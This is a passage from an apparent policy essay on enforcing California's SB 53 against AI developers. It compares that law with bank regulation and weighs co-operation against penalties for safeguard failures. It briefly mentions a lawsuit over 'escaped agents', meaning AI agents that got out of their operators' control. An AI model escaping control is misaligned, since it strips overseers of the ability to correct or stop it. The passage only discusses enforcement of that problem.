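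Hayne's evidence came from banks that had owed the general duty for years and had grown used to negotiating over it. AI developers have been under SB 53 for less than a year, too little time to show whether they will also come to negotiate over their duties. Bonta's experience is not a fair test either, because his 2025 talks concerned children's use of ChatGPT, while his lawsuit concerns escaped agents.

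Co-operation seems the better first response when a company makes an honest, documented judgment about a new kind of safeguard and turns out to be wrong. It is a poor response to a skipped test or a false statement. Even after an honest mistake, the company has to show officials enough of its records for them to check whether the safeguards have improved.
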